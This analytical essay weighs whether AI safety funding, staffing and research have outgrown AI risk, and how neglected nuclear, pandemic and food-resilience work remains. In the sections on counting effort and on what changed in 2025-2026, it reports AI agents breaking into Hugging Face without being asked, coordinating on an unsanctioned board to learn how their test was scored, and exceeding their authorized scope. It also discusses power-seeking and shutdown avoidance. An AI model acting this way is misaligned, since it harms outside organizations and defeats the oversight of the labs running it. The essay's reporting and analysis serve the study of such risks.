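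Mainstreaming was supposed to bring in large new donors, but the compiler of the July bulletin was struck by how little of that had happened. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for years, and AI's prominence had not yet brought in much money from the "newly converted". The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a small example. Its grants rose from $35 million in 2025 to $64 million in 2026, but the increase came from an established donor. Tallinn, the Cambridge co-founder who had been the fund's only funder, put in $34 million, and the other $29 million came from Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna is also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. In philanthropy, then, premise 1 is true mostly because people who were already convinced are giving far more.

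### Governments

Neither Britain nor the United States had a government institute for testing advanced AI in 2022, so growth since then can't be expressed as a multiple. The British department for science and technology budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The budget was meant "to maintain current operations", so as of October 2025 the British government did not plan for the institute to grow.

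A year later, in October 2026, the government changed its mind and promised the institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say over how many years. Spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise the institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year, or about $134 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same newspaper links the decision to security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", meaning cases where AI systems that act on their own do harm (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026).

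In the September 2025 head count, the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about ten people on governance, and the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's AI law, had about fifty. Adding the 75 listed for the British institute brings the total to about 135, up from none three years earlier. That is about one in eight of everyone on the two lists.

### Labs

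Safety spending inside the frontier labs may be the largest category of all, but outsiders know the least about it. The labs do not publish comparable safety budgets. Larsen's figure of $50 million for 2022 was a guess, and repeating the guess for 2026 would give a false impression of whether spending has grown.

Outsiders can identify some of the labs' safety researchers. The September 2025 lists include forty technical safety researchers at Anthropic, thirty at Google DeepMind, fifteen at OpenAI and five at Meta. A reader who knew the field thought DeepMind's team already had more than forty people. Lab employees also write a good deal of the published research. DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of the conference papers since 2019, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51.

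The sums that the labs disclose are small and usually pooled with other funders' money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has had an AI Safety Fund since late 2023. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund started with more than $10 million, some of it from charitable foundations and from Tallinn. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also back the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the British institute, but nobody has published how much each gave.

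### Promised money

Donors have promised far more than they have given. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund. The founders' pledge alone is about sixty times what Manifund expects all thirteen funders to give to AI safety in 2026.

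Very little of the pledged money can be spent yet. UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026) reports that each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the listing. Even if all seven gave away 80 percent of the proceeds at once, charities would get about $1.6 billion. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as revocable and not legally binding, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The pledge has since tripled in value because the shares are worth more, and it could shrink if their price falls.

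The money is also not promised to AI safety. The Associated Press spoke to charities working on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare that hope for a share, and one founder was reportedly about to support a savings program for American children. To use invented but plausible figures, if a tenth of the founders' pledge went to AI risk over ten years, that would be about $1.1 billion a year, enough to double Coefficient Giving's current AI giving. This would be a very large change, but each year's amount would be a hundredth of the total pledge.

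The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, committed $25 billion in 2025, to be split between curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience. Resilience includes model safety, but also biological and cyber defenses and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million of grants for AI resilience. Manifund's guess of $250 million for the year would be 1 percent of the $25 billion.

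### Is a dollar worth more before the wave arrives?

Promised money can affect decisions before anyone receives it. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs the detection work at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued that if an Anthropic stock listing was going to bring charities a great deal of money in 2026, ordinary donors could do more good by giving in 2025, while those charities were still short of funds. He said he would probably time his own donations accordingly.

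Suppose AI safety gets $2 billion this year and $6 billion next year. If each year has its own curve of diminishing returns, the logarithmic formula values a dollar at k/R, where R is that year's funding, so a dollar now is worth three of next year's. But returns may instead diminish with the total spent before very powerful systems arrive. In that case, a dollar adds the same amount whenever it is spent, and the wave of funding makes this year's dollar less valuable along with next year's. Kaufman's conclusion therefore needs a reason why early money buys something that later money cannot.

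Coefficient Giving says that resources received today are worth more than the same resources in two years. One of its reasons for expanding so fast is that organizations need time to hire, train people and make plans, and more money in 2028 can't make up for that lost time. A group that doubles in size in 2026 can make good use of a large grant later, while a group that stayed small could only save it. This argument is convincing for money that builds capacity, but weaker for a single research project that somebody could do equally well in 2028.

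The expected donations may also never arrive, because the market for AI shares could collapse or the new millionaires could keep their money. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" even for people who want to do it. Organizations that counted on FTX's grants remember its collapse, although Kaufman argued that gifts of honestly earned Anthropic shares could not be clawed back as FTX's were. Donors who give early because they expect others to follow lose little if the money never comes, since AI safety would still need their gifts, but an organization that hires early for the same reason could find itself unable to pay its staff.

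The argument gives a center less reason to move away from AI than it first appears. A researcher who starts in 2026 will mostly be working during the wave of funding, when money is plentiful and, in Coefficient Giving's view, people are scarce. Coefficient Giving already reports "more promising projects than there are people to work on them" and describes staff time as its own main constraint. If money and skilled labor are separate inputs, as in the model that multiplies the two, more money makes it easier to pay an extra researcher without making that researcher less useful. Coefficient Giving is also growing its non-AI programs in anticipation of the wave, so a donor to pandemic prevention could use Kaufman's reasoning just as well.

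### What should count

The centers care about existential risk, so it makes sense to count any work that would reduce it, whatever its label, though this rule is hard to apply.

In 2025 Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, labor, education and similar subjects. At $100 million a year, it would add almost a fifth to the 2025 total for philanthropy. Most of it should be left out of the count, since a program to retrain workers doesn't reduce the risk of extinction. But some of the democracy money might belong. Todd listed the concentration of power among the neglected problems within AI, and a government that used AI to make itself impossible to remove could cause the kind of permanent loss that defines an existential risk.

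Safety work on products is much harder to classify. A company has commercial reasons to train its chatbot not to insult users or help with weapons, and would do some of this even if nobody there had heard of existential risk. The conference papers lean toward this kind of practical work. Nearly three quarters fall under four headings: interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), training models to behave as intended, resistance to hostile inputs, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Only 34 of the 2,328 papers concern scheming and deception, and nine concern control, meaning ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it is working against the people who run it.

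The count should still include the four large headings, because a method that reveals what a chatbot is doing internally might one day reveal that a much more powerful system is lying. But this is uncertain enough that a paper on interpretability should probably count for less than a paper on control. Weighting papers this way greatly lowers the total but does not necessarily lower the growth rate, because work on scheming and on tests for dangerous capabilities hardly existed at these conferences before 2023.

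Only some security research addresses the risk of losing control of AI. The Treasury listed the AI Security Institute's £120 million alongside £60 million for a national "cyber shield" and £70 million for a center that will use AI to find weaknesses in important computer systems. Most of the cyber money is for defense against criminals and hostile states, who were a problem long before anyone worried about losing control of AI. The budget of the £40 million unit for rogue agents should count, however, because learning to detect and stop such agents is work on loss of control, even if on a small scale. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They coordinated the attack over several days.

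The head count needs a similar correction. The governance list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both focus mainly on harms that AI systems already cause and have fifteen people each. Removing them and three quarters of the Leverhulme Centre would cut about fifty people, a tenth of the governance total, which is well within the list's existing errors. The choice of definition changes the totals for funding and papers much more than the number of people at dedicated organizations.

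### The Covid comparison

Shulman thought that AI safety, like pandemic prevention after Covid-19, might get plenty of attention but little extra work, because it had "always had outsized media coverage relative to people actually doing something". Grilo was less sure that this was true of pandemics. He replied that even if nobody moved into work on the very worst pandemics, Covid may have drawn more people into work on pandemics generally, which has some value against the worst ones, and may have increased what governments would spend in the next emergency.

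Work on AI risk now meets Shulman's first test, which requires more than a few hundred people working directly on the problem. By September 2025, 1,100 people were doing so, or perhaps 900 to 1,000 excluding doubtful cases, and a much larger number of academics were writing about parts of it. Funding has grown even faster. In this respect, work on AI risk has not followed the pattern Shulman saw after Covid.

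Britain's Budget does not pass Shulman's other test, that governments put safety ahead of competing goals. The extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute is part of a package of more than £600 million that also includes £120 million to invest in British AI companies and buy their products, and the Treasury says security "will help drive adoption". The government is therefore funding safety where it expects safety to support growth. A real test would require giving up some growth for safety, which none of the spending described here did. So Shulman's pattern seems to no longer hold for the research community, but to have held so far for governments.

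This split matters for premise 1. A center that does technical research is entering a field with several times as many people as in 2022. Centers that want governments to make real sacrifices for safety also have more colleagues, but governments may not be much more willing to listen.

### The multiples

The table gives each series separately. The low multiple for people assumes that organizations founded before 2023 did not grow. For philanthropy in 2026, the low end of the range compares the firmer commitments with the high 2022 estimate, and the high end compares all expected funding with the low estimate. Even with all the donors and the British institute included, the 2026 total is about $2 billion, excluding lab spending. That is above the break-even point with biological risk for someone who gives AI no extra weight, but far below it for someone who gives AI a weight of ten.

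| Series | 2022 | Latest | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at AI safety organizations | 400 to 660 | about 1,100 (2025) | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Safety papers' share of three conferences | 1.0% | 8.3% (2026, one conference missing) | about 8 |
| Philanthropy, 2025 | $150 million to $250 million | about $570 million | 2 to 4 |
| Philanthropy, expected for 2026 | $150 million to $250 million | $1.5 billion to $1.85 billion | 6 to 12 |
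| UK AI Security Institute | did not exist | £66 million (2025/26) | none |
| Safety spending inside labs | about $50 million, a guess | undisclosed | unknown |
| Anthropic founders' pledge, for all causes | none | $112 billion on paper | not comparable |

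## Whether the danger from AI has grown faster than the effort against it

People who want the centers to stay with AI can accept all of these growth figures. They reply that donors, governments and researchers moved into the field because the danger came to look larger and closer. If the danger grew as fast as the effort, an extra researcher is worth as much as before, even in a larger field. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on the danger having actually increased by a large amount.

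### How large the increase would have to be

The next dollar is worth k/R, so if R rises tenfold, k (importance times tractability) must also rise tenfold to keep that value the same. If tractability hasn't changed, someone who gave AI a 1 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in 2022 would now have to give it 10 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent would have to be certain of catastrophe. The table, which also holds tractability constant, shows the probability needed to offset three amounts of growth: the higher estimate for staff at AI safety organizations, the high estimate for philanthropy in 2025, and a figure near the top of the range for 2026.

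| Estimate in 2022 | Offsets 2.8-fold growth | Offsets 4-fold growth | Offsets 10-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | 4% | 10% |
| 3% | 8.4% | 12% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% | 40% | 100% |
| 25% | 70% | 100% | impossible |

The reply is therefore easiest for people who were not very worried in 2022, and they are rarely the ones who give it.

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over a hundred years. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, he called the overall picture "mixed" and said that none of his numbers had moved far. He thought the race between companies was bad and the new attention from governments was good. He saw both good and bad in the shift to language models. They had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents, but he expected that labs could build agents out of them, as they since have. Leaders in the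 field gave a median of 25 percent in a February 2026 survey, but even that is only two and a half times his figure, and they were answering a somewhat different question. Some estimates fell, and a reader of the forum post *My AI vibes are shifting* asked why its writer had gone from 5 percent to 1 percent. If resources tripled over the same period, the next dollar would look one-fifteenth as valuable to that writer.

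Higher tractability could account for the rest of the increase. Researchers can now experiment on systems that misbehave, which nobody could do in 2012, so doubling resources may solve more of the problem than it used to. But some reasons for raising the probability are also reasons for lowering tractability. A researcher who raises the probability from 10 to 40 percent because attempts to make models honest keep failing has also learned that the problem is harder, so k increases less than fourfold.

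### What changed in 2025 and 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series from 2019. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 cut the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

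Sixteen hours is about 270 times as long as GPT-4's horizon. No funding series has grown nearly that much, but the comparison doesn't support the reply, because k depends on the chance of catastrophe and nobody thinks that chance has risen 270-fold. Longer horizons bring forward the date when models could do something terrible, but how much they raise the chance of catastrophe is still a matter of judgment.

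The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence of the danger. METR investigated the July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how their test was scored. OpenAI said it took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were probably responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

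Before these incidents, much of the evidence for this kind of misbehavior came from small demonstrations. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents will do unauthorized things to complete a task, and that a lab may be slow to notice. They are weaker evidence that such behavior ends in catastrophe, because the damage was limited and the labs responded by pausing some work. Incidents that frighten companies and governments into adopting better safeguards could even lower the long-run risk.

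Expert forecasts do not show a clear rise in the danger, though the latest ones predate the July disclosures. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert put that chance at 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. AI experts in the institute's 2022 tournament gave the same kind of event 12 percent, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute. The two groups of experts differ and the newer forecasts are conditional, so these figures don't prove that worry has declined, but they show little sign of a tenfold increase.

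The risk estimates of 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress also mean that evidence of faster progress can raise a center's estimate at most fivefold. The full increase applies only to a center that was sure of slow progress in 2022 and is sure of rapid progress now, and few centers can have changed their minds so completely. A fivefold increase would more than offset the growth in philanthropy up to 2025, but not the six- to twelvefold growth expected for 2026.

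People disagree about dates at least as much as about probabilities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60 percent, according to The Decoder. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) only around 2050, if it comes this century. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to be better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lab staff see more of the technology, but they also have a company to promote. Outside forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong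 in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that AI experts had given AI only an 8.6 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025.

### The argument from urgency

Even if k has not risen tenfold, AI could still deserve the next post because the work is more urgent. If only a few years will decide how AI turns out, work done after them is wasted, while work on a steadier risk is useful whenever someone does it.

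Suppose a center can fill two five-year posts, one after the other, starting now, with one on AI and the other on nuclear war. Let A and N be the values of the AI and nuclear posts if each starts now. If nuclear risk is steady over fifty years, starting the nuclear post five years late loses a tenth of N. If the next five years are certain to be the decisive ones for AI, an AI post that starts afterward is worth nothing. Putting AI first then yields A + 0.9N, while putting nuclear war first yields N, so AI should go first whenever A is more than a tenth of N. Such a deadline could by itself offset a tenfold rise in AI safety resources.

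The advantage is much smaller when the deadline is uncertain. If there is a one in five chance that the next five years are the decisive ones, an AI post that starts late keeps 80 percent of its value. Putting nuclear war first then yields N + 0.8A, and AI should go first only if A is more than half of N. Other risks can also have deadlines. In 2024 Ord pointed out that the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia would expire within two years, and thought the period could be especially important for people working on nuclear risk.

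One objection is that academic research is slow. A center has to win a grant, hire someone, let that person learn the subject, and wait for journals. If the AI project in the example takes five years and the deadline is five years away, it yields nothing even if it goes first, so the center should start with nuclear war. Short timelines make AI work more valuable only if it can be done quickly, and they make slow work nearly worthless. A center that can advise a ministry within weeks of an incident is more valuable when timelines are short. A doctoral program mostly isn't, because its students will finish in time only if the deadline is later, in which case their work is less urgent.

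### Skeptics about the size of the risk

The best-known evidence for low estimates is the 2022 tournament, which brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert at 3 percent. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win money for persuading others, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few changed their minds. A commenter quoted the study's finding that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts' higher estimate may partly reflect who signed up.

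The superforecasters' record doesn't show whether they or the experts are right about long-run risk. AI progress surprised the superforecasters more. They gave the results on four benchmarks an average probability of 9.7 percent, while the experts gave them 24.6 percent. But over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was unrelated to forecasters' views of long-run risk. The superforecasters' low risk estimates also don't rest only on a belief that AGI is far away. When a later survey asked them to assume AGI by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, still well below the experts' 6 percent on the same assumption.

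These numbers are not very reliable. Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages, though an institute employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against relying on such figures for government decisions. If that is right, the figures can't show whether the danger has kept up with the effort.

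In September 2026 Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, compared an AI escaping from a lab and killing millions with a virus doing the same. "It is no contest," he told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* "The worry is the virus." His view directly challenges a center that cares about global catastrophes, but is a less direct challenge to one that cares mainly about extinction, because a virus that kills millions leaves billions alive. Broad and Metz also quote Zack Korman, who saw the worry about AI develop at Oxford and thinks its adherents fit every event into a story they have told for more than a decade. This is a reason to discount insiders who say that 2026 confirmed their fears, especially if they would have said the same after a quieter year.

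The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the reasoning behind high estimates. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals will all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful and denies that this tells us what an agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To reach catastrophe, the argument has to show that many AI agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. He considers two ways of showing this:

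- Training can produce the wrong goal. An agent whose reward depended on seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that such cases mostly involve simple systems, while language models understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons.
- A theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues implies that under most possible assignments of value to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open than by letting people shut it down. Thorstad replies that counting possible values doesn't tell us which values training will produce. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, and a decent person is no likelier to harm her because of that.

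The reply about GPT-4o is the weakest part of his case, because what a model says in conversation is poor evidence of what it will do as an agent with a task. The break-in at Hugging Face showed this a month after his paper. But the break-in does not supply the missing step, because finding out how a test is scored is very far from taking permanent control of humanity. He concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the risk, which doesn't show that the risk is small. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* responds to this kind of doubt by arguing that urgent work is needed even if there is only a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology humanity might not survive. That is a good reason for somebody to work on AI, but a center can't use it alone to decide whether the next person should, since pandemics may pass the same test.

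Thorstad's other criticism concerns what a high estimate of risk implies. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) assumes that humanity faces the same total risk, r, every century. If work today cuts this century's risk from one danger, b, by 1 percent, the expected gain in future life is proportional to b/r. Ord's figures of 10 percent for AI and about 17 percent in total give a ratio of 0.6. If AI's risk rises to 25 percent and the other risks stay the same, the ratio becomes 0.79. AI's risk is then two and a half times as large, but the value of cutting it by 1 percent rises by only a third, because a species in that much danger every century has less future to protect. On these assumptions, the probabilities in the first table are too low to offset the growth in resources. Many people who worry about AI would reject the assumption of constant risk,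 since they expect a few dangerous decades and then safety.

However, the total risk r does not affect a center's choice between existential risks, because the value of work on AI and the value of work on pandemics are both divided by r. The criticism matters more for a donor deciding between funding a center and buying malaria nets.

### Whose choice the growth changes

The earlier comparison with biological risk shows that the growth in resources can settle only part of this disagreement. In 2022 AI safety received about 0.3 times as much funding as biology, so the next dollar was better spent on AI if AI's k was more than 0.3 times biology's. In 2026 AI safety receives about twice as much, if biology's funding has not changed, so AI's k now has to be more than twice biology's. The growth therefore reverses the choice only for people who put AI's k between 0.3 and 2 times biology's.

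Someone who agrees with Etzioni that biology is by far the greater risk might give AI a tenth of biology's weight. In that case, a center that concentrated on AI was already making a mistake in 2022, when the field was small, and the new funding for AI safety makes the mistake worse. Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for pandemics give AI a weight of 3 if the two problems are equally tractable, so AI still comes first, though not by much. Both rankings depend on the size of the risk rather than on neglectedness.

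The answer from the tournament's superforecasters depends on which outcome the center counts. They thought extinction by 2100 was about thirty times as likely from AI as from pathogens, so if the center counts only extinction, AI is the better focus before and after the growth, even on their low estimates. For catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, they gave AI 2.1 percent and pathogens 1.8 percent. That is a weight of about 1.2, and the better focus changes from AI to biology after the growth.

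Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament asked superforecasters to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risk. They gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. But when they had an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers to assign, they put AI first. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI was underfunded in 2022, even though it deserved less in total than nuclear war. Anyone who favored AI for that reason has to reconsider now that work on AI risk gets several times as much money as it did then.

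## How neglected the other catastrophic risks are now

A center gains by moving a staff position from AI to another risk only if that risk is both grave and short of resources (premise 4). Total spending is a poor measure of that shortage, because governments and donors would still spend most of the same money on nuclear weapons or public health if nobody worried about the end of civilization. So for each risk, it also matters how much of the money goes to addressing the worst outcomes and whether that amount has grown since 2023.

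### Nuclear war

In May 2024 Todd put philanthropic funding for nuclear security at perhaps $30 million a year. He mentioned the figure only in passing, but it is close to the 2021 total in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that draws on a database of foundation grants. The yearly totals there rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $27.2 million in 2021.

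The departure of the MacArthur Foundation, which Ord credits with about 45 percent of the field's funding, is the usual explanation for the fall, but other donors must also have been giving less, or giving less regularly. Yearly totals had already been falling for two years when the foundation made its decision public in July 2021. It spent $100 million on nuclear work between 2015 and 2020 and a last $30 million between 2021 and 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*, and had announced in *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* that it would leave the field once those grants ended.

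People also disagree about the size of the funding gap in nuclear security. In 2024, Ord described a "massive collapse", with nuclear experts leaving for other careers. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because Toma's figure allows for new donors and MacArthur had already cut its giving from about $17 million a year to $10 million.

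Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives the most recent total, about $45 million a year worldwide, and says less than half goes to the work most relevant to catastrophic risk. That leaves roughly $20 million for preventing the worst wars. The rise from Todd's $30 million may reflect only a difference in counting methods. Longview raises money for this field, so it has more reason to understate the total than to overstate it.

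Some new donors have arrived. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest private funder left, launched a consortium to reduce nuclear dangers with up to $10.2 million. *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* lists the other donors as Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation joined later. Nearly 500 groups and researchers applied to the first round, and twelve projects won a total of $5.4 million, according to *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

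This is less new money than it seems. On the same day, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) announced twenty grants. Eight of them, worth about $3 million, are Carnegie's share of the consortium's awards. The two announcements add up to $13.6 million, but only about $10.7 million if those eight grants are counted once. The other funders put about $2.4 million into the consortium's round. A second call for proposals, offering grants of up to $1 million each, closed in May 2026, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*.

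Philanthropic funding to reduce nuclear risk therefore looks flat or slightly up since 2023, at about half its 2018 peak. Meanwhile, the danger has grown. New START, the arms control treaty whose end Ord had foreseen, expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States and Russia were not negotiating a successor. Longview reports that China is adding about a hundred warheads a year.

### What nuclear budgets buy

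The United States plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over the next decade, or about $95 billion a year. Its civilian budget for arms control, safeguards and threat reduction is about $2.3 billion a year, according to Longview, and faces proposed cuts. The civilian budget is about a fortieth of the spending on nuclear forces, but about fifty times what philanthropists worldwide give to reduce nuclear risk.

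The $95 billion pays for submarines, missiles, bombers and warheads that deter attacks by threatening retaliation. Someone who thinks deterrence has prevented a nuclear war since 1945 can reasonably count part of that money as risk reduction. But if deterrence fails, it does nothing to help people survive the war, and larger arsenals could kill more of them.

The clearest example is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. A defense ministry has little reason to study this, since the results won't help it win a war and might make its threats less believable. A finance ministry has little reason to pay for protection either, because most of the people a plan against global famine would save live in other countries, and each government can hope that another will draw up the plan. A risk can be neglected despite large budgets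 because the budgets serve national purposes, while much of the harm would fall abroad.

The $2.3 billion is harder to exclude. Arms control bears directly on a war between great powers, while safeguards and threat reduction aim more at keeping weapons material away from terrorists and new nuclear states. One stolen bomb could kill a great many people, but it would not end civilization. A fair count would include only part of this budget, but nobody has published one.

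Private money can also pay for things officials cannot do, such as informal talks between scientists and former officials when governments are not speaking. Longview cites the Pugwash Conferences, where donors paid for scientists to meet across the Iron Curtain, and says they helped shape the 1963 test ban treaty and the 1972 missile defense treaty.

### Engineered pandemics

Ordinary health spending gives some protection against the worst pandemics, because a laboratory that can identify an unknown virus is useful whether the virus came from an animal or another laboratory. This makes the total spending relevant to these pandemics hard to estimate, which is why the worked example used a quality-adjusted $1 billion.

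Biosecurity spending in Britain covers a wide range of risks. In 2025 the government committed a billion pounds to a network of centers to prepare the country for "deliberate, accidental or naturally occurring" incidents, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. Farm animals were a large part of the reason. High-containment laboratories at Weybridge, which handle animal diseases, were in poor condition and urgently needed renewal, according to the UK government's *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment* (2025). New ideas got far less. UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats*, a 2026 competition for ways to detect, prevent and respond to biological risks, offered up to £2 million in total.

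The government went further in October 2026. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports a £165 million package, with £100 million to set up the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the lab up to £200 million more, mainly in credits for their own models. The lab can't use those credits to pay staff, and they cost the companies less than their face value.

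Not all of the £165 million is aimed at engineered pathogens. The lab will work on "a wide range of biological risks", including ones that AI makes worse, and will start with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. A list of priority pathogens is of limited use against an organism designed to be unlike anything on it. Detection is more promising. Ord is enthusiastic about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. He also favors filtering indoor air or treating it with ultraviolet light, since that works against new diseases and requires little effort from the public, but this is not among the lab's first tasks.

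If half of the £165 million counts and the government spends that half in one year, it would add about $110 million to the $1 billion for biology, an increase of 11 percent. That would hardly change the comparison with AI.

The direction of change is more informative. Ord, like Shulman, was disappointed by the response to Covid-19, and in 2024 he called spending on future pandemics weak in Britain and worse in the United States. Britain's 2025 and 2026 commitments are a real change, though the 2026 commitment came because of AI. It was larger than the £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which the government announced at the same time, and two AI companies are among the lab's main backers. Premise 4 is therefore only partly true for pandemics now, because some of the money that AI attracted has gone to biosecurity.

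### Food without sunlight

A nuclear winter and a very large volcanic eruption would threaten most people in the same way. Particles high in the atmosphere would dim the sun, crops would fail in many countries at once, and people far from the war or the volcano could starve.

Very few people work on how to feed the world through such a period. The best-known group, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), studies foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed and sugar made from plant fiber, and ways to move hardy crops to new regions. In April 2025 it made an emergency appeal for $800,000 to avoid cutting half of its programs, a sign that funding was shrinking. If the threatened half cost about that much, the whole organization was running on about $1.6 million a year, less than a thousandth of what donors are expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

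Nuclear funders have mostly put their money into work on subjects other than the aftermath of a nuclear war. Only one of the consortium's twelve projects is mainly about the effects of such a war, a model that the University of Wisconsin–Madison is building with $491,000. None has food supply as its stated subject. Three projects on nuclear weapons in outer space received a total of $1.36 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* lists the consequences of nuclear use and "civilizational resilience" among the other areas it will consider, after deterrence and the competition between nuclear powers.

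Governments spend heavily on farming and food reserves, but they plan for droughts and price shocks, when a country can import the food it failed to grow. Importing wouldn't work if the exporting countries had lost their harvests too.

On Ord's figures, volcanoes add only a little to the case for this work. In *The Precipice*, he estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, a tenth of his figure for nuclear war. But they do make the value of the work depend less on the risk of nuclear war, because food research would be useful after an eruption even if nuclear deterrence never failed.

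### Does a small budget make the next dollar valuable?

Food resilience and nuclear risk both have little funding, but a field can have little funding because its work doesn't achieve much. The best direct evidence that good work goes unfunded comes from the consortium. Longview says the $5.4 million in awards was chosen from more than $68 million in promising proposals, so about 8 percent of that amount was funded. Longview wants donors to give, so it has an incentive to call too many proposals promising. Still, if only a fifth of the $68 million deserved support, another $8 million of good work went unfunded, even though reviewers had already read the applications.

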